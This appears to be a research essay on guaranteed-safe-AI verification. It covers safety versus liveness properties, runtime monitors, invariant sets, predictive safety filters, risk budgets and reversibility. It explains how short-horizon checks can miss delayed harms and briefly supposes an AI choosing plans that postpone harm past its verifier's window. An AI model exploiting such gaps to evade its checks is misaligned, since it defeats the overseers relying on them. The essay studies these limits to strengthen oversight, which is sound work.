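Neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds argues that checking recoverability requires an equally long prediction. Dickson's essay came before Ammann's appeal to recoverability, and Hatfield-Dodds's reply to Ammann only dismissed useful overapproximations in general. But the argument is easy to make, because anyone who claims a leaked pathogen is still containable has to predict how fast it will spread, when a vaccine will be ready and how many people will take it. In the train example, a single stopping distance replaced the long prediction.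 It is unclear whether a pandemic has anything like a stopping distance, and a court system seems less likely to have one.

Some of the best support for the premise about precursors comes from the proposal's advocates. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may track it well in normal situations but stop doing so once an AI optimises for the substitute, an example of Goodhart's law. Their suggested near-term projects include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, but that guarantee wouldn't cover any pathogen nobody had thought to list.

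The critics mostly assume, without stating it, that optimising for short-term results favours plans that delay harm, although the remark that an unfriendly AI could wait comes close to this premise. An AI could choose such plans without hostile intent. Suppose a verifier approves 1,000 plans for cutting a factory's costs over the next month, and the ten cheapest save money by postponing essential maintenance. A random choice would pick one of those ten 1% of the time, but an AI that minimises the month's costs would do so every time. Dalrymple's plan would reduce this tendency by capping the AI's score, for example once the chance of success reaches 98%. Experiments could test how much the cap helps.

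The critics also largely assume that people may notice harms too late. Dalrymple's plan depends on the opposite, since his shutdown timer is useful only if people can recognise a mistake when the time runs out. He also requires the specification to be good enough to keep most humans "physically and mentally intact". But a population can be healthy and sane and still lose its ability to change course, as in gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence as AI takes over their roles. Data on how long societies have taken to notice slow harms from drugs and chemicals would be better evidence than either side has offered.

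## Which statements about delayed harm a finite check can settle

Short guarantees, renewals and runtime monitors all depend on what people can learn in a limited time. People can tell after a month of observation whether a pandemic began in that month, but no finite period of observation can show that a damaged court system will never recover, because it might recover later. Computer scientists defined this difference precisely for programs that run indefinitely, and their definitions also work for statements about the world.

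### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, called a history. If the program stops, its final state repeats forever. A property is a set of histories. For example, the property "the courts never close" contains every history in which the courts are open in every state.

A safety property is one whose every violation has a bad prefix, meaning a finite stretch of history after which the property fails whatever happens next:

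If a history violates P, then it has a finite beginning such that every history starting that way also violates P.

"The courts never close" is a safety property. If they close on day 90, the first 90 days are a bad prefix, because reopening on day 91 doesn't change the fact that they closed.

A liveness property is one that every finite history can still satisfy:

For every finite history a, there is a continuation b such that a followed by b satisfies P.

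"The courts eventually reopen" is a liveness property because, however long the courts have been closed, they might still reopen. No finite period of closure can therefore prove the statement false.

Because Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" in its broader sense, a safety specification of theirs could be a liveness property, or neither kind.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose a rule requires that a quarantine not end before a vaccine arrives, and that the vaccine eventually arrive. The first requirement is the safety property and the second is the liveness property.

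The proof works for any property P. The safety part forbids every history that has a bad prefix for P, and the liveness part forbids only the histories that violate P without having a bad prefix. Together they forbid exactly the violations of P. The second part is a liveness property because it allows at least one continuation of every finite history. If some continuation satisfies P, the liveness part allows it. If none does, the finite history is already a bad prefix, and the liveness part allows all its continuations because the safety part forbids them. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) adds a mechanical way to make the split for properties that a suitable finite-state machine can recognise.

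Any property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties, provided that there are at least two states. Two requirements can therefore conflict even though checking a finite record against each one separately would never find a violation. For example, "officials eventually take every decision themselves, permanently" and "the AI eventually takes every decision, permanently" can each still come true after any finite history, but they can't both come true.

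These definitions limit what we can settle by observing a system for a finite time, but a finite proof can cover an unlimited future. Alpern and Schneider explain that proofs of safety properties rest on a condition that stays true at every step, while proofs of liveness properties usually rest on a quantity that can't keep falling forever. For example, if a court has 400 old cases, closes at least one a week and accepts no new ones, it will clear its backlog within 400 weeks. We can prove this without simulating those weeks, but only if the court follows both rules throughout them.

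### Five specifications

Suppose every state records whether an AI-caused pandemic has begun and how well institutions are working. Suppose also that institutions have already declined once, so "recover" refers to a single recovery.

| Specification | Kind | Can a finite history refute it? | Can a finite history confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-caused pandemic ever | Safety | Yes, once one begins | No |
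| No AI-caused pandemic within 30 days | Safety | Yes, once one begins | Yes, after 30 days |
| Institutions eventually recover | Liveness | No | Yes, once they recover |
| Institutions recover within two years | Safety, provided that time advances | Yes, after two years without recovery | Yes, if they recover in time |
| Recovery always remains possible | A claim about branching futures | No | No |

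"No AI-caused pandemic ever" is a safety property even though it covers the whole future, because every violation includes a day on which the pandemic has begun, and nothing that happens later can undo that. The history up to that day is a finite "bad prefix". If an AI's output leads to a pandemic on day 240, the history passes all 239 earlier daily checks. Another output might take eight years, and no fixed number of days is long enough to catch every violation.

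Thirty days of history are enough to show whether the 30-day version of the specification holds. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) uses the term co-safety for properties that a finite history can always confirm when they are true. The 30-day version is both a safety and a co-safety property, which makes it well suited to a short guarantee, but it allows a pandemic that begins on day 31.

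The specification "institutions eventually recover" has no bad prefix, because even after 50 years of weak courts, recovery might begin in the 51st. Observation alone therefore cannot establish that erosion is permanent. A recovery would confirm the specification, but only because it concerns a single decline. If it required a recovery after every future decline, no finite history could confirm it either, since another decline might always follow.

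Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a promise of something good by a deadline behaves much like a safety property. If institutions must recover within two years, then two years without recovery are a bad prefix, because no later recovery can meet the deadline.

The conversion depends on time moving forward, as Henzinger (1991) explains in *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*. An endless log in which every entry is dated 1 January and none records a recovery violates the two-year requirement. But no finite part of it is a bad prefix, because the next entry could still record a recovery before the deadline. Real calendars advance, so ruling out such logs excludes nothing that could happen. Ruling them out also lets an engineer write the requirement in its natural form, as a promise, and verify it with the usually simpler methods for safety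 properties. Ouaknine and Worrell prove in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* that a computer can always determine whether requirements in one formal language for such deadlines are consistent.

But the two-year specification is stricter than the original, since it counts a recovery in the third year as a failure. Its bad prefix is also at least two years long, so a one-day window is still far too short to observe a violation.

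The statement "recovery always remains possible" concerns futures that may never happen. If institutions stay weak for a century, we couldn't tell from that history alone whether recovery was impossible or people had the means to recover and never used them. If institutions do recover, that shows recovery was possible given how events went, but not that it would have been possible however else they might have gone.

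In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1995) notes that linear-time temporal logic, a standard language for describing single histories, has no formula for "always possible", but that one can still prove such a claim about a particular model. His example has two counters that start at zero. At each step, the system moves one counter up or down by one, but it can move the second only when the first is at zero. It is always possible for the second counter to reach 17, because from any state the system can return the first to zero and then move the second to 17, though it may never do so.

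To prove that recovery remains possible, somebody would describe a way back from every state the model allows, much as the braking controller provides a way to stop the train. Lamport stresses that such proofs are about the mathematical model, and he values them mainly as a check that the model makes sense. A model of a court system could easily include a path to recovery that no real government would take.

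### When a bad prefix ends

The length of a bad prefix depends on which continuations count as possible. Suppose the train from the earlier example, which travels at 30 metres per second and needs 450 metres to stop, is 440 metres from a red signal. If every conceivable continuation counts, including those in which the train stops instantly, the bad prefix ends only when the train passes the signal. But the bad prefix has already ended if only continuations that obey the laws of braking count, because even with full braking the train will pass the signal about 25 seconds later.

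The bad prefix generally ends when the harm appears, but it can end earlier, at the point of no return, if we consider only the histories that the world model allows. Henzinger's definitions support this restriction, because he defines safety and liveness relative to any condition on histories, and a world model is such a condition. He also shows that stronger conditions can turn liveness properties into safety properties. For example, if a model ruled out courts recovering after ten years without independence, "institutions eventually recover" would have a bad prefix of ten years at most. Nobody has established such a law, so using this model would mean assuming what is in dispute.

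A short check can rule out a distant harm. The foreign fish in the earlier example take ten years to wipe out the native species. If the world model includes the fact that the fish always take over and nobody can remove them, the bad prefix ends on the day they are released, so a verifier that checks only one day ahead can reject the plan. It doesn't have to compute the ten years because biologists have already put that conclusion into the model. If they haven't, the same verifier will find no violation.

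A sound overapproximation can obscure the point of no return because it may include histories that could not really happen. These extra histories err on the side of caution when the verifier has to show that no allowed history contains a harm. But they can also make an unavoidable harm look avoidable. If the model allows for the fish dying out by themselves, their release is no longer a bad prefix, since one allowed continuation avoids the harm. Extra histories also make Lamport's kind of possibility easier to prove. If a model allows a vaccine to arrive at any time between one month and ten years after a leak, it includes a history with a timely vaccine even if no laboratory could produce one in time.

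The remedy is to separate what people or the AI can choose from what they can't. A state should count as recoverable only if some available policy leads to recovery under every event the model allows. The extra histories then make the check more cautious again, as long as they add only events outside anyone's control, not new options for the people responding.

*Reactive Safety* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2011) makes this separation for systems that respond to inputs. Its example is a coffee machine with two rules. When someone presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at once or eventually brew coffee. When someone presses the emergency button, it must stop brewing at once and never brew again. The first rule looks like a liveness property because it sets no deadline for brewing. But once the machine accepts an order, it can no longer guarantee that it will obey both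 rules, even if the customer later gets the coffee, because someone might press the emergency button before it brews. It can be sure of obeying both only by answering every order with a failure message.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that must guarantee that institutions eventually recover. Suppose a hostile government could permanently abolish the courts while they are weak, and the AI could do nothing to stop it. The AI can then guarantee recovery only by preventing the courts from becoming weak, so a guarantee about the distant future limits what may happen today.

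We can also lose the guarantee before the harm becomes certain. After a pathogen leaks, there may be no response that contains it in every case the model allows, but it might still die out by chance. A verifier that checks for recoverable states would flag the leak, while one that checks only for bad prefixes would flag nothing until harm was certain. The stricter test gives earlier protection but also rejects many plans that would have turned out well.

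### What a runtime monitor can decide

A verifier examines many possible histories before the AI acts, while a runtime monitor observes one history as it unfolds. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes monitors with three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated and undecided. If a requirement says that something must always hold, a monitor can return "violated" but never "satisfied". A monitor for "no AI-caused pandemic ever" would therefore remain undecided unless such a pandemic occurred. A monitor for the 30-day version could return "satisfied" on day 30.

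No monitor can ever report a violation of a pure liveness property. A monitor for "institutions eventually recover" would remain inconclusive through any number of bad years, so the lack of a reported violation would provide no reassurance.

Even a correct report of a violation may not help prevent harm. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) explains that a violation of a safety property cannot be repaired. A monitor with a world model raises the alarm at the point of no return instead of when the harm becomes visible. This may help people prepare, but it is by definition too late for prevention. To prevent harm, the alarm has to come while the state is still recoverable. In the train example, the backup brakes at 460 metres because an alarm at 440 metres would be too late.

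Monitors can also test the assumptions behind a proof. According to *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), it is difficult to build one monitor for all the exact assumptions, but engineers can isolate smaller ones and monitor those, such as whether the system started in a suitable state. An alarm is most informative if the failure of the assumption usually means real danger. The paper proves that if the model and the assumption track danger with errors of at most e₁ and e₂, the chance that the system stays safe after the assumption fails is at most e₁ + e₂. With errors of 5% and 10%, at least 85% of such failures would end in a safety violation.

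Assumptions about the distant future also have long bad prefixes. Suppose a verifier treats a leaked pathogen as containable because the world model predicts that a vaccine will be ready within 100 days. Without further information about the vaccine's progress, a monitor can refute this assumption only on day 100. If containment required the vaccine by then, the alarm comes too late. A world model can therefore shorten a harm's bad prefix by relying on an assumption that takes just as long to test.

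### Comparisons with a world without the AI

The classification above assumed that every state records whether an AI caused the pandemic. Real records contain infections and deaths, which can be enough to refute "no pandemic ever". Refuting "no AI-caused pandemic ever" also requires evidence that the AI caused the outbreak, meaning that it would not have happened without the AI.

Dalrymple's proposed penalty for changing the world's course depends on the same kind of comparison, as does the definition of harm in the appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues. In that definition, each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default value that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a plan leads to an outcome with a value of 0.6, and doing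 nothing would have led to one with a value of 0.8. The plan caused harm if the default is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5, even though the same things happened.

Such a specification isn't a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* requires that examining a history alone be enough to determine whether it satisfies a property. Suppose 1,000 people die in an epidemic under an AI's plan. The plan did well if 1,200 would have died without it and badly if 900 would have, but the history is the same in both cases.

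Statements about probability raise a similar problem. A year without a pandemic is compatible with a risk of one in a million and with a risk of one in ten. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications of both kinds, since their specifications don't have to classify each history as meeting or violating them.

Computer scientists have extended the idea of safety to comparisons between histories. In *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), a violation can be a finite set of finite histories. A requirement is called 2-safety if showing a violation never takes more than two histories. In computer security, for example, what an outsider can see must not depend on secret data, and showing a leak takes two histories that differ only in the secret. A verifier can test this by modelling two copies of the system side by side.

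A verifier could compare an AI's plan with doing nothing by running the world model twice, once with the plan and once without it, while keeping the weather, accidents and other outside events the same. It would then look for a forbidden difference between the two histories. If the specification limits the difference at every moment, a finite pair of histories is enough to show a violation, though they may have to cover many years before a forbidden difference appears.

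A runtime monitor can't make this comparison because, as Ehlers and Finkbeiner put it, a monitor "cannot follow two branches at the same time". In their example, a system must react differently to two inputs, but the monitor observes only the reaction to the input that arrives. Manolios and Trefler extended the definition of safety to branching futures, but under their definition a violation may involve a finite tree of alternative histories, only one of which happens.

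People can sometimes find a substitute for the missing branch. If an AI advises a randomly chosen half of a country's hospitals, the other half shows roughly what would have happened without it. This works less well for a pandemic, which spreads between the two groups. For a country's court system, there is no second country with the same history whose courts never used AI. In such cases, the do-nothing branch can only be predicted with the world model, and no later observation can directly show that the prediction was wrong.

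## Whether safe windows add up to a safe future

Short guarantees can protect a system indefinitely if each one also ensures that another will be possible when it ends. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, provides exact conditions under which this works.

### A car that passes its checks and crashes

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so this one needs 40 metres, which takes four seconds.

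A verifier that checks only one second ahead can be correct every time and still fail to prevent a crash. Suppose the specification requires only that a car doesn't hit a wall, and the car is 30 metres away, travelling at its top speed of 20 metres per second. The car passes the check because it will still be 10 metres from the wall a second later. But the crash is already unavoidable, because even if the car immediately brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 metres per second.

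Suppose the car, like the train in the earlier example, must also have room to stop at the end of the window. To keep its speed for another second, it needs 60 metres: 20 to travel during that second and 40 to stop. At 59 metres the verifier rejects the plan to carry on, so the car brakes and stops 19 metres short of the wall. This stricter check protects the car only if it applies while the car still has room to stop. At 30 metres no plan could pass, because the car needs 40 metres to stop.

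*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety over time depends on finding the states from which a system can keep satisfying its constraints.

### Invariant sets

An invariant set is a set of states that a suitable policy can keep the system inside forever, whatever the modelled disturbances do. Engineers call a set control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action leads to another state in it. For the car, one such set contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which

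d ≥ v²/10

Full braking keeps the car inside this set because the car's distance from the wall and its stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second. The difference between them therefore stays constant until the car stops.

This is also the largest invariant set for the car, since a car with less room will hit the wall whatever it does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves more generally that no fixed rule for choosing actions can guarantee that a system starting outside the largest invariant set will stay safe forever.

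We can show that a set is control invariant by looking only one step ahead. If every state in the set has an action that keeps the system in the set, the next state has such an action too, so the system can stay in the set indefinitely. This is why a single stopping distance could replace a long prediction in the train example.

### Why a safe plan always exists at the next step

Model predictive control is a widely used method that plans over a limited horizon. At each step, the controller plans the next N actions, carries out only the first, measures the new state and plans again. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) sets out the standard scheme, in which each plan must end in a chosen set of states called the terminal set.

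The method needs a property called recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller can find an acceptable plan now, it will be able to find one at every later step. A control invariant terminal set guarantees this, by a short induction:

1. The controller has an acceptable plan of N actions, which passes only through safe states and ends in the terminal set.
2. It carries out the first action. If the model is right, the system is now where the plan predicted, and the other N − 1 actions still lead safely to the terminal set.
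3. Because the terminal set is control invariant, some further action keeps the system inside it for one more step.
4. Adding that action to the remaining N − 1 gives an acceptable plan of N actions, so the argument applies again.

The controller doesn't have to use this plan, and usually it will find a better one. The proof only needs the plan to exist.

A good terminal set can replace a long horizon. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that a longer horizon lets the controller start from more states if the terminal set is a single resting point, but not if it is already the largest invariant set. An engineer who knows the car's stopping distance can therefore check one second ahead, while one who knows only that a stationary car is safe has to plan the whole stop. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026)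 states that the horizon must then exceed the stopping time under maximum braking, which is four seconds for this car.

Terminal sets are often hard to design, and simplifying assumptions can make them far too conservative. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) drops the explicit requirement that each plan end in such a set and instead puts a heavy penalty on the last part of the plan. From suitable starting states, the plan with the lowest total penalty then ends near the target, because staying away would add more penalty. But the proof still assumes a region around the target in which the controller makes steady progress, and this region serves the same purpose as the terminal set.

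### Filtering the actions of a learning system

The same induction can make an untrusted controller safe. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a predictive safety filter that sits between a learning algorithm and the machine it controls. The algorithm proposes an action, and the filter searches for a backup plan that starts with this action and ends in a terminal set. If it finds one, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter changes the action as little as it can to make such a plan possible. If it can't find any new plan, it follows the rest of the last one. Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* proposes a backup controller for AI that relies on the same principle.

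Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright from hanging down, without going more than 5 degrees past the top. Their terminal set contained states in which the pendulum hung within 30 degrees of straight down and moved slowly, so applying no force was safe. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of practice, it reached the top without breaking the limits. Without the filter, the learning algorithm broke the limits.

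The filter's model of the pendulum was imperfect, so it planned with limits that tightened at each future step. With the paper's settings, the limits were 38% tighter by the 20th and last step of each plan. At the 58th step, the same formula would tighten them by more than 100%, so no plan that long could satisfy them. Plans of 20 steps could still protect the pendulum indefinitely, because they ended somewhere safe.

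This depends on the model's errors staying within the assumed bounds at every future step, the same difficulty that makes the (1 − e)^n bound shrink. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a recovery mechanism that tolerates some violation of the limits while steering the system back to where safe plans exist. This is sensible for a pendulum, which can swing a little too far and come back, but it would help less after a pathogen has escaped from a laboratory.

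### Certificates for learned controllers

Finding an invariant set is usually much harder than it was for the car. The standard method computes the largest one over a grid of states, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier certificate often takes less computation. It is a function of the state that is never negative inside the set, together with a proof that suitable actions can keep it from falling below zero. For the car, d − v²/10 is such a function.

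When nobody can write the function by hand, a neural network may be able to learn it. ARIA counts on this in its Safeguarded AI programme, since checking a certificate can take far less work than finding one. AI can do the search, and people only have to trust a small checking program. But a learned certificate can be wrong, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that it guarantees nothing until somebody verifies it. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reduces the computation needed by checking the certificate during operation, only for states the system might soon reach. This gives up some of the long-term assurance, because a flaw may be found only when the system is close to the states it affects.

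Some of these methods now handle very large systems. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a road network with 1,000, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. The method relies on monotonicity, meaning that increasing any state variable or input never reduces any state variable later. If more cars on one road never lead to fewer cars on another, the verifier can focus on the worst cases at the edges of the safe region. The unsafe states must also have a simple form, so that adding cars to an overcrowded network never makes it safe.

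Epidemics are not monotone, because people react to them. More cases this week may mean fewer next month if people stay at home. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, although the larger model may be less precise.

### Risk budgets

Where certainty is impossible, a regulator could limit the probability of catastrophe instead. A limit of one catastrophe per thousand years allows a daily risk of about 2.7 in a million. If a verifier could prove a limit of one in a million for each day, the daily limits would add up to about 0.4% over ten years. This sum is an upper bound on the total risk whether or not the days are independent.

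Shorter windows need stricter limits on the risk per window. With one-minute windows, a target of at most one catastrophe per thousand years allows a risk of only about two in a billion per window. A verifier that can't prove a bound lower than one in a million would be good enough for daily windows, but with one-minute windows that bound would allow roughly one catastrophe every two years.

No fixed daily limit on the probability of harm keeps the total risk low forever. At one in a million per day, the limits add up to 37% over a thousand years and pass 100% before three thousand. To keep the total below 1% forever, the limits have to shrink, for example by starting at 0.5% for the first year and halving every year. The limit for the 20th year would then be about one in a hundred million. It is hard to see how a model of the world could improve fast enough to justify such limits.

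The budget limits delayed harm only if the verifier counts the probability of leaving the set of recoverable states, even when nothing bad will happen within the window. If it counts only catastrophes inside the window, a car 30 metres from the wall has no risk for the next second.

Probabilistic guarantees of permanent safety also require invariant sets. If every permitted state carries at least a 1% chance of leaving the safe region within a year, the chance of staying inside falls towards zero, and is at most about 0.004% over a thousand years. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that a system has some chance of staying safe forever, from at least one starting state, if and only if the safe region contains an invariant set, meaning one that no modelled disturbance can push the system out of.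 The theorem assumes that disturbances are independent, always follow the same distribution and stay within a known range.

This method produces a guarantee with no time limit from limited data. It first computes an invariant set from the known range of disturbances, then uses samples of past disturbances to bound the probability that the system reaches this set safely within a fixed time. The samples don't need to cover what happens after that. But the method requires knowing the range of possible disturbances, which for a society would mean knowing the worst war, crash or invention that could occur.

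Small errors in a model can lead to large ones over an unlimited horizon. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) explains that a bound on the error at one step doesn't generally extend to infinitely many steps. For example, if a model puts the daily risk of failure at zero and the true risk is always one in a million, its forecast for tomorrow is almost perfect. But the system is certain to fail eventually, even though its probability of ever failing is zero under the model.

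### What a supermartingale certificate adds

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. One example is a gambler's money when she plays only fair or losing games. If she starts with £1 and can't borrow, her chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long she plays. If it were higher, she could stop as soon as she reached £1,000 and expect to finish with more than £1. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

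A supermartingale certificate for safety uses this result by giving every state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every catastrophic state, and never rises in expectation from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a catastrophe is then at most the current score.

Suppose each infected person in an outbreak infects 0.8 others on average, and 1,000 new infections in one generation would be catastrophic. The score is the number of people infected in the current generation, divided by 1,000. Its expected value falls by a fifth with each generation, so it qualifies as a certificate. If five people are infected now, the chance that any later generation reaches 1,000 is at most 0.5%. This bound covers the outbreak's entire future, although we calculated only one generation ahead. If each person infected 1.2 others on average, the expected score would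 rise and the certificate would fail.

An engineer may be able to show only that the expected score rises very slowly. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use a standard bound for this case. If the score starts at no more than η and its expected value rises by at most β per step, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least

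1 − (η + βN)

Here β has the same effect as a fixed risk budget for each window. With η at 0.001 and β at one in a million per day, the upper bound on the risk reaches about 0.5% after ten years and keeps growing. If β is zero, the bound stays at 0.1% however long the period.

For delayed harm, the main advantage is that the score has to reflect a risk as soon as an action creates it. Suppose a laboratory leak raises the chance of an eventual catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%. A valid score must then be at least 0.05 on the day of the leak, even if nobody will fall ill for months. A verifier that looks one day ahead could therefore reject a plan sure to cause the leak, because the plan would raise the expected score. Such a score is hard to construct, since somebody has to prove that it properly accounts for every route from a leak to a catastrophe.

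Current methods are far from doing this for a society. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural certificates of this kind for systems with about ten state variables. It describes earlier methods for systems that change in discrete steps as mostly limited to low-dimensional ones.

A certificate also gives a runtime monitor something to test before a disaster. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that in effect bets against the certificate. It can't expect to profit while the certificate is valid, so sustained winnings are evidence that the model is wrong. In one example, a robot climbs a hill in tiny steps and is modelled as slipping backwards a quarter of the time. If it really slipped half the time, a monitor that staked as much as the rules allow would typically multiply its money by 100 in about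 34 steps. Raising an alarm only after a hundredfold gain keeps the chance of ever raising a false one below 1%.

A robot can take 34 steps in less than a minute, but 34 observations of an institution's health take 34 years if statisticians measure it once a year.

### Hidden and slow variables

The car's invariant set assumes that its brakes always work equally well. Suppose they wear until they can slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car now needs 50 metres to stop, but a verifier that uses the old figure still accepts a distance of 45 metres. From there, the car would hit the wall at about 6 metres per second. This wear may build up over years without affecting any of the verifier's checks.

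The original proof is still valid for a car whose state consists only of distance and speed, but a real car's state also includes the condition of its brakes. If an engineer adds this variable, braking alone can no longer keep the car inside the set forever, so the policy must also include regular servicing.

Expertise can wear out in the same way. Suppose an agency has 100 officials who can decide cases without AI, and needs at least 60 of them to keep operating if the AI stops. It lets the AI decide every case, and each year a tenth of the remaining experts retire or lose their skills. The number falls below 60 late in the fifth year. If training replacements takes two years, the agency has to start before the end of the third year, while it still has at least 75 experts. A check that only counts current experts against the minimum of 60 will keep passing for about two years after the last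 chance to avoid a shortage.

The agency's terminal set must therefore include the number of experts, the time it takes to train more, and perhaps the supply of people willing to do the job. A specification based on the quality of the AI's decisions would leave out all three.

Infections can be hidden as well as slow to show their effects. Suppose a leak infects one person, infections double every three days, and contact tracing can contain an outbreak of up to 1,000 infections. If doctors recognise the first case 30 days after the leak, there are already about 1,000 infections, and the outbreak is about to become too large for tracing to contain. A check based on known cases would have found none during those 30 days.

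Schoellig and colleagues acknowledge that many learning-based control methods assume the controller can measure the state. If it can't, a cautious verifier has to account for every state that fits the measurements. For example, after a possible pathogen leak, zero known cases might mean no infections or a thousand. Unless enough people are tested to rule out the larger number, the verifier can't certify that any outbreak is still containable.

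The backup also has to work when people need it. Using a car's driving software doesn't usually change how its brakes work, except through wear. An institution's backup is its people, and relying on AI may change what they know, whom they trust and whether they still have the authority to intervene. ARIA lists a related open problem for its programme, which is whether institutions can absorb such technology without losing the channels through which people keep them broadly aligned with human interests. Those channels would have to be part of the state that the guarantee covers, and there is no agreed way to measure them.

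### Where an invariant set can be written down

An invariant set removes the need to make a new long-term prediction for every window, but somebody still has to know which variables affect the distant future, how they change and what the backup can do about them.

This is still better than predicting the long-term effects of each AI output, because people can do the difficult work once, publish it and reuse it for years. ARIA expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Experts can read and criticise a list of state variables.

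The approach works best where physical laws or engineering rules limit what can matter. Suppose a reservoir's gates can release 500 cubic metres of water per second, and the largest flood in the model brings in 800 per second for ten hours. The reservoir then has to absorb the difference, 10.8 million cubic metres. If the operators always keep that much space free, and have time to restore it between floods, then in the model the water will never overtop the dam. Sediment slowly fills reservoirs, but engineers know this and can measure it.

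Road networks are similar, since engineers can count the vehicles and know how many each road can carry. Alavi and colleagues also tested their method on models of power systems and of interacting animal populations. The population models show that the method can in principle apply to biology, although a model with a few species leaves out most of what happens in a forest.

A pandemic falls in between. If the pathogen is known, the data on its transmission are good, and there is enough capacity for testing and tracing, epidemiologists could describe a set of outbreaks that remain containable. For a new pathogen, they would have to guess the transmission rate and allow for people refusing to cooperate. The set of states they could still call containable might then include only those in which nobody had released the pathogen. A verifier could still use that set, but it would have to prevent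 the release rather than rely on containing the outbreak afterward.

Nobody can yet write down a convincing invariant set for courts, elections or the press. Governments could still adopt partial ones, such as a rule that at least 75 of an agency's officials must decide cases without AI every year. This would protect the agency's expertise, but it wouldn't stop a government from ignoring the officials' decisions.

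## Whether requiring reversible actions can replace predicting consequences

An invariant set for a society is hard to specify because someone has to know which variables will matter years from now. Requiring an AI's actions to be reversible seems to avoid this problem. If people can undo whatever the AI does, they don't need to predict the consequences, because they can wait until trouble appears and then reverse the actions.

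Computer scientists first developed the idea of requiring reversible actions for small simulated agents, and in 2026 several groups applied it to agents built on language models. Economists had reached a related conclusion about wilderness and motorways in the 1970s.

### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. The model is ergodic if from any state some policy is certain to reach any other state eventually. No mistake is permanent in an ergodic world, but some mistakes in the real world are, such as crashing a model helicopter.

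Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require only that the agent can return with at least a set probability, written δ. The agent leaves its home state and explores until somebody recalls it. Its exploration is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

This probability reflects the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings as well as bad luck. Suppose a rover can drop into a gully whose only exit is equally likely to be north or west, and it will have enough power to try only one direction. The gully certainly has an exit, but if the rover drops in, its chance of getting home is 50%.

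Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient general method. Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that is quicker to check. They simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain, where it could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. An ordinary exploring agent soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring certain return was impossible, but with δ at 0.98 the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as the ordinary agent, and with δ at 0.70 about 11 times as much.

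That rover began with a rough map of the slopes, but the simulated robots in *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) learn for themselves what they can undo. Each robot trains two policies, one that does the task and one that puts everything back. Before every action, the robot estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. In one task, where an arm pushes a puck that it can knock out of reach, the robot eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets.

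Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. This is tolerable when the robot only loses a puck, but an AI that learned about pathogen leaks this way might have to cause one first.

### Penalising lost options

A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out making an omelette, because breaking an egg can't be undone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to argue for a penalty instead. The agent loses some reward for each option it closes off, so it can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

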